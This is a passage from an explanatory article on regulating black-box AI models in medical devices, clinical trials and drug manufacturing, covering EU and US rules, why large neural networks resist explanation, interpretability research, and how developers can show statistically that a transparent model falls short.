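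The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". An AI feature inside a device no longer counts as one if its only role is something such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger someone's health. This could help the maker of a scanner whose network only predicts when the machine needs servicing, but it does not help the maker of diagnostic software, because the software is itself the device.

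The relationship between the device regulations and the AI Act could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising both device regulations, and the European Parliament (2025) describes the proposal as an attempt to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers. Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, told RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, that the proposal would give the device regulations precedence and effectively move the AI Act's requirements into them. Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal.

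### The draft rules for drug factories

The draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in the manufacture of medicines and active substances. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) gives 7 July 2025 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the deadline for comments.

The draft limits critical applications to frozen models with deterministic (repeatable) output, but these models need not be transparent. A frozen image network with millions of weights can give the same photograph the same score every time, even though nobody can explain how. The draft therefore allows many black-box models. It excludes large language models because they may give different answers to the same question.

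#### Explanations and confidence scores

Under the PIC/S draft, the system should record during testing which features contributed to each decision, where applicable with SHAP, LIME or a heat map. Someone then reviews these features before approving the test results. Suppose a network rejects cracked vials. If the heat maps highlight the crack, the reviewer has some reason to trust the network. If they highlight a reflection on the neck of the vial, the network may be responding to the lighting in the test photographs, even if its test score is good. PIC/S does not ask manufacturers to compare the black box with a transparent model or to produce a heat map for every vial in routine production.

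Where applicable, the system should also log a confidence score for each prediction during testing. Manufacturers need to set a threshold so that the model decides only when suitable, and should consider having it mark very uncertain cases as "undecided". An operator could then inspect those vials by hand.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that these controls suit conventional classifiers better than language models. A language model can give a plausible reason for its answer, but that reason is also generated text and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Its next-word probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true, so a wrong answer may not get a low score.

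#### Testing and later changes

An expert in the manufacturing process has to define the acceptance criteria before testing starts. The criteria may differ between subgroups, such as types of defect, and should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. To replace human inspectors, a manufacturer therefore needs to know how many defective vials the inspectors miss. Drapeau points out that most organisations have never measured this.

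Test data should include common and rare variations, and the manufacturer should verify its labels, for instance by using several experts. If the company splits off test data from a common pool before training, PIC/S wants developers to have no access to it. If a small company cannot separate its staff in this way, someone who may have seen the test data can work on the model only with a colleague who has not.

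Once the model is in use, the manufacturer has to assess any change to the model, the surrounding system or the physical objects it examines, and decide whether to repeat the tests. Even a new type of glass could require repeating them. Regular monitoring should pick up other changes, such as worse lighting or a gradual shift in the input data.

#### When an operator makes the decision

Under the draft, a manufacturer may put less effort into testing a model if an operator makes the final decision with the model's help. The manufacturer then has to describe the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer tested the model.

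In Drapeau's view, the less a company can show about the model, the more it has to show about the operator. This comes closer than section 2.5.5 does to the idea that oversight can make up for a weakness in a model, but the oversight makes up for reduced testing, not for a missing explanation. The company also needs evidence that its operators perform consistently, so naming a responsible person is not enough.

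The FDA has used its existing manufacturing rules to act against poor human review of AI output. In April 2026 it sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter with a separate section on inappropriate use of AI. According to Drapeau, the company had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### The 2026 workshop and the state of the text

The exclusion of generative models was the most disputed part of the draft. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that the regulators had finished reviewing the comments by April 2026, and that many respondents opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies. These respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical the task was and what controls surrounded the model.

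The EMA held a workshop on the question. Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June, and the group drafting Annex 22 reviewed it in private on 1 July. The opening topic was how to regulate models that adapt or give variable output. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned this topic to a speaker from EFPIA, the European drug industry's association.

Much of the discussion concerned guardrails, which are controls around a model that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page, the agency asked the experts how reliably guardrails can stop fabricated data, how they can stay effective when the model changes, and what human oversight is still necessary once they are in place. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

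The EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report. Drapeau takes the event as a sign that the agency may relax the exclusion, but says this is a personal interpretation. The annex was still a draft on 11 August 2026. According to GMP Compliance's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors' work plan provides for a final text to reach the European Commission by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a regulators' meeting in June put publication in early 2027. A manufacturer choosing a model now can treat the draft as the best available guide for a frozen classifier, but not yet for a language model in a critical task.

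### One network in three uses

Suppose a company designs a network that takes an image and returns a score between 0 and 1. It trains the network on X-rays of hands to score joint damage from arthritis. Later it retrains the same design on photographs of filled vials, where a high score means a likely defect. The table shows the main rules for each use.

| Use | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
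| A doctor sees the joint score when choosing a treatment | MDR now; the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028 | Device regulation, because the network analyses a medical image |
| The joint score is the primary endpoint of a late-stage drug trial | EMA reflection paper, including section 2.5.5 | FDA's draft framework for AI evidence |
| The retrained network rejects vials on a production line | Annex 11 now; Annex 22 once it is final | FDA manufacturing rules, and the draft framework where the model supports decisions on quality |

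If doctors used the network, it would be regulated as a device in both the United States and Europe, however its output was explained. For the American market, the company could instead build software that matches a radiologist's report of the joint damage to treatment guidelines. That software might meet all four criteria. The doctor could read the guideline and see why a treatment was on the list.

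In the EU, the company would focus on what the doctor needs to know to interpret the score. It might state in the instructions how often radiologists agreed with the network, and that it never tested the network on children. From August 2028, a new version would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements on human oversight.

The trial can use the same frozen network, but the company now has to justify its choice of model to the EMA. A transparent alternative might measure the gap between the bones at each joint and add up the results. If that method is robust and performs well enough, the case for the black box is weak, even if doctors already use the network in their clinics. The regulatory impact is also high, because the score is the primary endpoint. Under the FDA's draft framework, the network's influence would be lower if radiologists also scored the images and their readings counted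 towards the result.

The AI Act probably matters less in the other two settings. The trial model is a tool for drug development, so it would usually fall outside the high-risk category unless it is also a medical device. The vial network performs quality control. The Omnibus excludes quality control from the definition of a safety component only where it is unrelated to safety, and a company might find that hard to argue for a network that looks for broken glass in an injectable drug. The implications for medicines are still being worked out, and in June 2026 the regulators' data steering group asked Commission staff to summarise them.

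On the production line, the person who approves the test results needs the explanation, because they have to check that the network responds to real defects. The company might also want to test the network less thoroughly and have an operator inspect every vial it rejects. The operator would recover good vials rejected by mistake, but would never see a cracked vial that the network had accepted. For the operator to catch those, the company would have to send accepted vials for inspection too.

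## Why some models cannot be fully explained

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people call a model opaque. A company may keep the model secret, the person looking at it may lack the training to read it, or it may be so complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

Even a simple model can be opaque if its vendor keeps it secret. For example, a vendor could sell a nine-item pneumonia score and refuse to publish how many points each item carries. Doctors could not check the score, but the vendor could fix this by disclosing a single page, which a regulator can request in confidence. A model can also be opaque to people who lack the training to understand it. A patient may not understand a published formula that a statistician can read at a glance, but a plain-language leaflet would help.

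A hospital's image network may be opaque because the company keeps its weights secret, because the hospital's staff lack the expertise to interpret them, and because the model is too complex. Publishing the weights and hiring a machine-learning engineer would address the first two problems, but the complexity would remain, and only complexity makes a model a black box. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that this opacity keeps AI out of many safety-critical uses because nobody can fully set limits on how a model will behave.

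### A network small enough to follow

Neural networks are not opaque by nature. Take a tiny one that scores the danger of pneumonia from three yes/no inputs: raised urea, fast breathing, and an age of 65 or over. Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The middle layer has two units, and the network replaces any negative result there with zero:

- unit 1 = urea + breathing − 1
- unit 2 = age − breathing

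The last layer combines them: score = 0.1 + 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.2 × unit 2.

For a 70-year-old with raised urea and normal breathing, unit 1 is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and unit 2 is 1 − 0 = 1, so the score is 0.3. If the same patient starts breathing fast, unit 1 rises to 1, unit 2 falls to 0, and the score becomes 0.7. There are only eight possible combinations of inputs, so a small table can list the network's score for every one.

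| Raised urea | Fast breathing | Score, under 65 | Score, 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A doctor reading the table would notice that, when urea is normal, an older patient who breathes fast gets a lower score than one who breathes normally. An engineer can trace this fault to the minus sign before "breathing" in unit 2 and correct it.

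Even in this network, raised urea has no fixed effect. It adds 0.6 when breathing is fast and nothing when breathing is normal.

### What changes with millions of weights

The network that analyzes a tissue photograph does the same kind of arithmetic on 150,528 numbers. Nobody can draw up a table of its outputs for every possible picture, because even if each number could only be 0 or 1, the count of possible pictures would have more than 45,000 digits.

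A single layer of 1,000 units, each with a weight for every input, would contain about 150 million weights. Someone doing one multiplication a second would need almost five years to do that layer's multiplications for one photograph. Image networks usually need fewer weights because they apply the same small group of weights across the whole picture, but they still commonly have millions.

Each photograph has a formula, but it does not help much. Once an engineer knows which units output zero, the rest of the network reduces to a weighted sum of the inputs. Two units allow at most four combinations of zero and non-zero, and so at most four formulas, while a thousand units allow up to 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. The engineer could print the formula for one biopsy photograph, with its 150,528 terms, but a slightly different photograph might fall under another formula.

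#### Features with no clinical name

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce error, whether or not its units come to match concepts in a pathology textbook. A unit in a biopsy network might respond to a mixture of stain colour, spacing between nuclei and fine texture that pathologists have no name for, and this mixture may still predict disease well. Amodei describes a similar problem in biology, where AI has become much better at predicting DNA and protein data, but often through patterns that people find hard to understand.

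People may be able to learn some of these features. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters study concepts from the program AlphaZero by solving puzzles. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they understood the concepts to some extent, although it was hard to tell how completely. Pathologists might learn a new tissue feature in the same way, but an engineer would first have to isolate it.

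#### Concepts spread over several units

A network can also represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose a vial-inspection network has two units in one layer. A crack activates unit A, a loose fibre activates unit B, and an air bubble activates both. An engineer who studies only unit A will see it respond to both cracks and bubbles, and may conclude that the unit has no clear meaning. Later layers can distinguish the three defects only by using the activations of both units together.

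This arrangement fails when a vial contains both a crack and a fibre, because the two units then respond as they would to a bubble. If such vials are rare, the mistake adds little to the error that training reduces, so training can leave the arrangement in place. Researchers call this arrangement superposition, and they disagree about how much of it occurs in real networks.

Some concepts take several numbers to represent, even when a model has enough units. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes research on image models at Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which "rabbit" takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another.

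#### Interactions among inputs

Thirty laboratory values form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and more than a billion groups of all sizes. The values in any group could interact, as urea and breathing do in the tiny network. Most of these interactions are probably negligible in a real model, but an assessor does not know in advance which ones. An ordinary feature attribution gives each input one number, so it cannot show which inputs acted together.

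#### Equally good models with different reasons

If nearly every older patient in the training data also had raised urea, one model could rely on age and another on urea, and both would score equally well on similar patients. Their predictions would differ at a hospital where many older patients have normal urea, and nothing in the original data would show which model was right.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease in medical images. The networks differed only in the random numbers used in training. They performed about equally on ordinary test images, but their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

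An explanation applies only to one fixed version of a model. If a developer retrains the network to the same accuracy, the new version may reach its answers differently, and the old explanation may no longer hold. Transparent models can also fit equally well for different reasons, but an assessor can compare two scores and see, for example, that one uses age and the other urea.

### The cost of computing an explanation

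A computer can search a model's behaviour much faster than a person can, but some questions are hard for computers too. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compared how much computation it takes to answer the same questions about different types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They assumed full access to the model, yes/no inputs and a yes/no decision, and they required exact answers and a method that works for every model of the given type. Their networks replace negative values with zero, as the tiny pneumonia network does.

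| Question about one patient | Decision tree | Points score with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of this patient's inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

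"Fast" here means in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time method is known. None exists if P differs from NP, which most computer scientists believe but no one has proved. The hard entries are NP-complete in the first two rows and #P-complete in the last. The "harder still" entry belongs to the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers think is strictly harder than NP.

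The tiny network shows where the difficulty comes from. Its unit 1 gives 1 only if urea *and* breathing are both 1, so it works as a logical "and". A unit that computes 1 − urea works as "not". An engineer can build any logical formula from enough of these units. Finding out whether some change to the inputs could turn the network's "no" into "yes" then means finding out whether the formula can ever be true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

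These results do not divide models neatly into transparent and black-box, because a decision tree is hard to analyse on one question and a points score on another. The difficulty for the points score arises only with very large numbers of points. CURB-65 has five yes/no inputs, so a computer could check all 32 possible combinations and answer all three questions immediately. The results also concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to analyse, and a developer may be satisfied with an approximate answer. If P differs from NP, the theorem rules out a tool that quickly gives exact answers to these questions for every network a company might submit.

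### Why a short summary leaves something out

Even with unlimited computing time, an explanation must be short enough for someone to read. A model that makes a yes/no decision from 20 yes/no facts about a patient has 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts to cover. A rule could assign "yes" or "no" to each combination independently, so there are 2^1,048,576 different rules.

A page of 3,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, holds 24,000 bits. At most 2^24,000 different pages are therefore possible, far fewer than the number of possible rules. Almost every possible rule has no exact description that fits on one page, or even on twenty, whatever language the author uses.

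The argument assumes that the summary must be correct for every possible patient. It also covers all possible rules, but training does not pick a rule at random, so a network with millions of weights might follow a rule that fits on an index card. If no exact description of the network's behaviour is that short, any description that fits on the card will be wrong for some patients or leave them out.

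A summary of a model can omit important cases. A fair summary of the tiny pneumonia network is that it gives a high score to patients with raised urea and fast breathing, but this misses the faulty scores for older patients with normal urea. With a large network, a developer can measure how often the summary and the network agree. Even if they agree on 97% of test patients, the other 3% may be the patients with unusual disease.

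### Can researchers read the units directly?

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a field that tries to reverse-engineer networks into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. If the field succeeded completely, some of today's black boxes would become interpretable in the EMA's sense. In late 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about how close it was to that goal.

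An early obstacle to explaining models was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that unrelated concepts shared neurons because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. They began to train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts before studying them.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier*, 2026). He also retrained the image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no understandable neurons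 in the original network's last layer, but 99 to 100% were easy to interpret in the improved version.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

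Other studies give him some support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The team still found some neurons with genuinely unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helped produce the name "John" for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

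#### From readable parts to a readable whole

Knowing what each neuron does would not be enough to make a large model easy to follow, because the model uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied made the model's predictions only slightly worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same small loss of accuracy. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed to process one token (roughly a word or part of one) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

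Perfect labels for all 286,000 neurons would not solve the problem of scale. A person reading one label a second would need more than three days to read them all for a single token, and would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

Even when a model's concepts are clear, the connections between them can mislead. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that a model passes many concepts through a narrow shared channel, so two concepts that never occur together can end up with a strong connection that is useless or harmful. An engineer reading the weights like a computer program could mistake this connection for part of the model's method.

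Critics think Cammarata's conclusions go too far. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. A researcher can identify what most neurons do and still be unable to reconstruct how a model produced a particular answer.

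#### Why two large teams changed direction

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that this had proven difficult. The team now prioritises safety work that could bring benefits within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and others, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards specific problems with measurable results.

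Anthropic has had more success with translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to put an internal state into words and another to rebuild the state from that description. Omitting too much makes the rebuilt state less accurate, so training favours descriptions that keep useful information. But training does not directly reward truthful or readable explanations, and the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic uses tools of this kind in monitors but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

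#### Medical images

Most of this research concerns language models, while many black-box models in medicine classify images. Image classifiers are often much smaller, which makes them easier to explain, but tissue is harder to label than everyday objects such as cats and cars.

Le and colleagues at the pathology company PathAI trained a sparse autoencoder on a pathology model in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024). Some of the separated features correlated with the number of particular cells in the image, such as plasma cells and lymphocytes. Nakka (2025) applied the method to mammograms in *Mammo-SAE*. Features linked to masses and suspicious calcifications often overlapped with the regions experts had marked, and the analysis also revealed confounding factors that influenced the model.

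A developer could use such findings to look for shortcuts, such as a feature that responds to scanner markings, but the findings do not fully explain how the model gets from image to diagnosis. Matching one feature to lymphocytes does not show what the other features do or how the model weighs them all for a particular patient.

### What an assessor can still know

A black box is opaque in one respect, the path from input to output. Assessors can learn a great deal about everything around it.

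| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the images came from, who graded them, how often graders disagreed, and which patients are missing | Which patterns in the data the model uses |
| Architecture | What information enters the model and whether the same input always gives the same output | What the units respond to |
| Training record | Which versions the developers tried, how they chose one, and whether the test set stayed separate | Whether an equally accurate version would reach its answers differently |
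| Measured behaviour | Error rates by patient group, site and scanner, and the effect of deliberate changes to an input | What happens with inputs unlike those tested |
| Failure patterns | The kinds of case in which errors cluster | Why the model got a particular case wrong |

A model's inputs limit the information it can use. A network that receives only a biopsy photograph cannot look up the patient's age in the medical record, though it might infer something about age from the tissue. Experiments provide other evidence. For example, an engineer can change only the stain colour in 500 photographs and measure how much the scores change.

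*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) reviews the long-running argument over whether this is enough for medicine. Alex London argues that doctors often rely on well-tested associations without knowing the causes, and that accuracy should come before explanation. Christian Herzog replies that trust also needs justification and accountability. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want explanations to be causal hypotheses that scientists can test and possibly refute.

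London's argument is strongest when the conditions of use are close to those of the tests. A tablet with an unknown mechanism contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a network's input changes when a laboratory alters its stain. If people don't know which features the network uses, they can't be sure in advance whether such a change matters, so they have to test it.

In Boge and Mosig's view, even a complete trace of the network would not be a sufficient explanation, because it would show how the network turned an image into a score but not what caused the patient's disease. Mattioli and Pelillo suggest that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs an account of the mechanism or of what would happen under a different treatment.

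Even if a model makes no errors in 300 independent test cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. This upper limit applies only to patients like those tested. If they were all adults, the test sets no upper limit on the error rate in children.

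## Showing that a transparent model will not do

EMA accepts a black-box model only if the developer shows that transparent models fall short in performance or robustness, but it does not prescribe how to show this. The obvious way is to test the black box against good transparent models, under rules the developer sets before anyone sees the results.

### Choosing serious rivals

A developer can make any black box look necessary by comparing it with a weak transparent model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are inaccurate. An assessor would expect the comparison to include current versions of several of the following types of model.

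| Type of model | How a person follows it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Each input has one weight, and the weighted inputs add up to a risk |
| Points score, such as CURB-65 | The doctor adds up whole-number points |
| Additive model | Each input has its own curve on a graph, and the readings add up |
| Decision tree | A short series of yes/no questions leads to the answer |
| Model built on named concepts | A person or program measures things with clinical names, such as the share of inflamed tissue, and one of the models above combines them |

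Quality varies within each type of transparent model. Rudin points out that rounding a regression's weights tends to give an inaccurate points score, and describes software that searches for the best whole-number points directly. Additive models have improved too. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add a graph for a pair of inputs that interact.

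A large additive model may have dozens of graphs, and EMA sets no limit on how many a transparent model can have. A doctor could read each graph, but would not add up fifty readings at the bedside. A developer might therefore argue that such a model is not transparent, but that would be a poor reason to choose a neural network, which is even less transparent.

For images, the serious alternative to a black-box model is usually a model built on named concepts, such as inflamed tissue, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. If a neural network measures these concepts, the system is not fully transparent, but a pathologist can still compare the measurements with the slide.

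### Tuning and testing on equal terms

The developer should train all the models on the same patients and, as far as possible, the same information. If the network receives a scan and the regression receives only age and sex, the comparison mostly measures the value of the scan. The developer should also put similar effort into tuning each model. A comparison that tries 500 settings for the network and only the default for the regression would not be convincing.

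Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the procedure in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They compared how well ten models identified which of 442,067 respondents to a US health survey had ever had a heart attack. They tuned the conventional models on validation data only, and used the test data once for each model and set of inputs. They measured performance mainly by AUROC (often just AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They fixed a margin of 0.005 before the test, and counted the transparent model as non-inferior if it was worse by less than that, after allowing for chance.

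EMA requires more than a performance margin over a transparent model, because the transparent model can be worse and still satisfactory. The developer also needs a minimum standard, perhaps based on how many cases specialists find today. If neither model meets that standard, the developer has no model to submit.

EMA also wants to see how results vary under cross-validation, in which the developer repeats training and testing on different splits of the development data. This shows whether a good result depended on a lucky split.

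### A comparison on 1,000 patients

Suppose a company tests a transparent model and a black box on the same 1,000 unseen patients, 100 of them ill.

| | Transparent model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged (true positives, TP) | 70 | 80 |
| Ill, missed (false negatives, FN) | 30 | 20 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 60 |
| Healthy, cleared (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 840 |

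The transparent model is right for 880 patients and the black box for 920. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 900, so by plain accuracy the transparent model looks worse than useless, although it finds 70 ill people. EMA suggests the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as a better measure, because it uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

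A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

- Transparent model: (70 × 810 − 90 × 30) / √(160 × 100 × 900 × 840) = 54,000 / 109,982 ≈ 0.49
- Black box: (80 × 840 − 60 × 20) / √(140 × 100 × 900 × 860) = 66,000 / 104,096 ≈ 0.63

These figures depend on the cut-off above which each model flags a patient. With a lower cut-off, the transparent model might also find 80 ill people, but it would also give more false alarms. The developer should choose both cut-offs by the same rule, using validation data.

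#### Is the gain larger than chance?

The totals in the table are not enough to judge whether the difference in ill patients found could be due to chance, because that depends on how far the two models agree. Suppose both models find the same 65 people, the transparent model alone finds 5 more and the black box alone finds 15 more. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 15 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If instead both find the same 56, and each alone finds 14 and 24 respectively, the chance is about 14%, and the ten extra patients are no longer good evidence that the black box is better. The drop in false alarms from 90 to 60 is stronger evidence, because it would pass the usual 5% test however much the models' false alarms overlapped. For the MCC, the developer can repeatedly draw 1,000 patients at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed,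 and see how much the difference between the models varies.

The minimum standard is harder to test. Suppose the company required in advance that a model find at least 75% of ill patients. With only 100 ill patients, the transparent model's true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 78%, and the black box's from 71% to 87%. Both ranges include 75%, so the company has not shown that the transparent model fails or that the black box passes. To show both, it would need about 330 ill patients, or 3,300 patients in all, if the percentages stayed the same.

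A small test can also miss a real difference between models. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* compares regression with machine learning on 78 patients. The AUCs were 0.881 for regression and 0.885 for the best machine-learning model, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.031 or more. It rightly warns against treating the result as proof that the models perform equally well.

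#### Does it hold elsewhere, and does it matter?

Another hospital may have a different share of ill patients, which changes the MCC even if the models' detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. If only 2% of patients were ill, the two models' MCCs would fall to about 0.27 and 0.38. EMA gives the MCC as an example of a measure that is insensitive to such imbalances, but this overstates its insensitivity. A company comparing hospitals should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

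Those rates can also change from one hospital to another. If the black box found only 65 of 100 ill patients at a second hospital, and the transparent model still found 70, the company could no longer rely on the first result.

For every 1,000 patients at the first hospital, the black box detects ten more ill people and raises 30 fewer false alarms. This is a large benefit if the disease is a treatable cancer and each alarm leads to a biopsy. But if the follow-up is a repeat blood test, and doctors would identify the ten missed patients a day later without harm, a black box is hard to justify.

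### Where black boxes win

Much medical data is tabular, with a row for each patient and a column for each value, such as age or blood urea. On such data, transparent models often perform almost as well as black boxes. In the heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, the explainable boosting machine, a transparent model, had an AUROC of 0.8430, and the best black box had 0.8440. The choice of inputs mattered far more, since every model lost about 0.05 when the researchers removed two inputs that people tend to acquire only after a diagnosis of heart disease. The transparent model's AUROC also stayed within 0.002 when they applied the model unchanged to the next year's survey.

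*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar result across 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. The explainable boosting machine had a mean AUC of 0.9188, slightly ahead of two black boxes made of many decision trees, at 0.9174 and 0.9168. The paper's own more compact models trailed by 0.6 to 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the loss in performance that people attribute to transparency may therefore come from making models compact.

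The newest black boxes for tabular data are foundation models, large networks pretrained on simulated tables. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested three of them on simulated patients whose true risks were known. One of them, TabPFN-3.5, predicted risk about as accurately as a form of logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios. It was more accurate in the other four, which all had only 200 training patients and a rare outcome. However, Ebrahim's margins for equivalence were so wide that even a perfect model would have counted as merely equivalent to regression in 12 of the scenarios.

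Other recent work favours black boxes. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, compared ten models on eight hospital datasets. Two black boxes, CatBoost and an earlier TabPFN model, ranked in the top tier, but most of the other neural networks for tabular data were unstable. The ranking alone does not show whether the difference in performance would matter to a patient.

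Reviews of single conditions point both ways:

- For leaks after stomach cancer surgery, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* gives a pooled AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression. Only two machine-learning studies contributed, and the difference could be chance.
- For strokes in which reopening the artery does not help the patient, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* gives a mean of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning results ranged from 0.65 to 0.98, probably because many of the studies were small.

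Black boxes have a much clearer advantage on images and signals than on tabular data. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tabular data with meaningful columns, but accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep networks as generally the best models where data is plentiful, and additive models as competitive on tables, particularly small ones. In a table, someone has already described the patient in named values. A network that reads a raw scan or heart trace has to find useful patterns itself, and some of these may not correspond to any named value that a transparent model could use.

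An assessor should therefore be more sceptical of a black box that uses 20 laboratory values than of one that analyses biopsy photographs. The developer of an image model still has to compare it with a transparent model, because one based on named measurements may be good enough for the task.

### The pneumonia model that learned asthma lowers risk

A case from the 1990s shows what a comparison of test scores can miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a research project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

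Another model in the project consisted of readable rules, and one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have put them in danger.

The researchers assumed the network had also learned that asthma was protective. They knew ways to correct that fault, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Perhaps it also rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively. The project chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower score. The regression had the same fault with asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

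A held-out test set would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care. The pattern would even have raised the network's score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box models. It, too, associated asthma with lower risk. Its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that these patterns had the same cause. An expert could redraw or delete any of these graphs without retraining the model.

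### Rudin's case and London's

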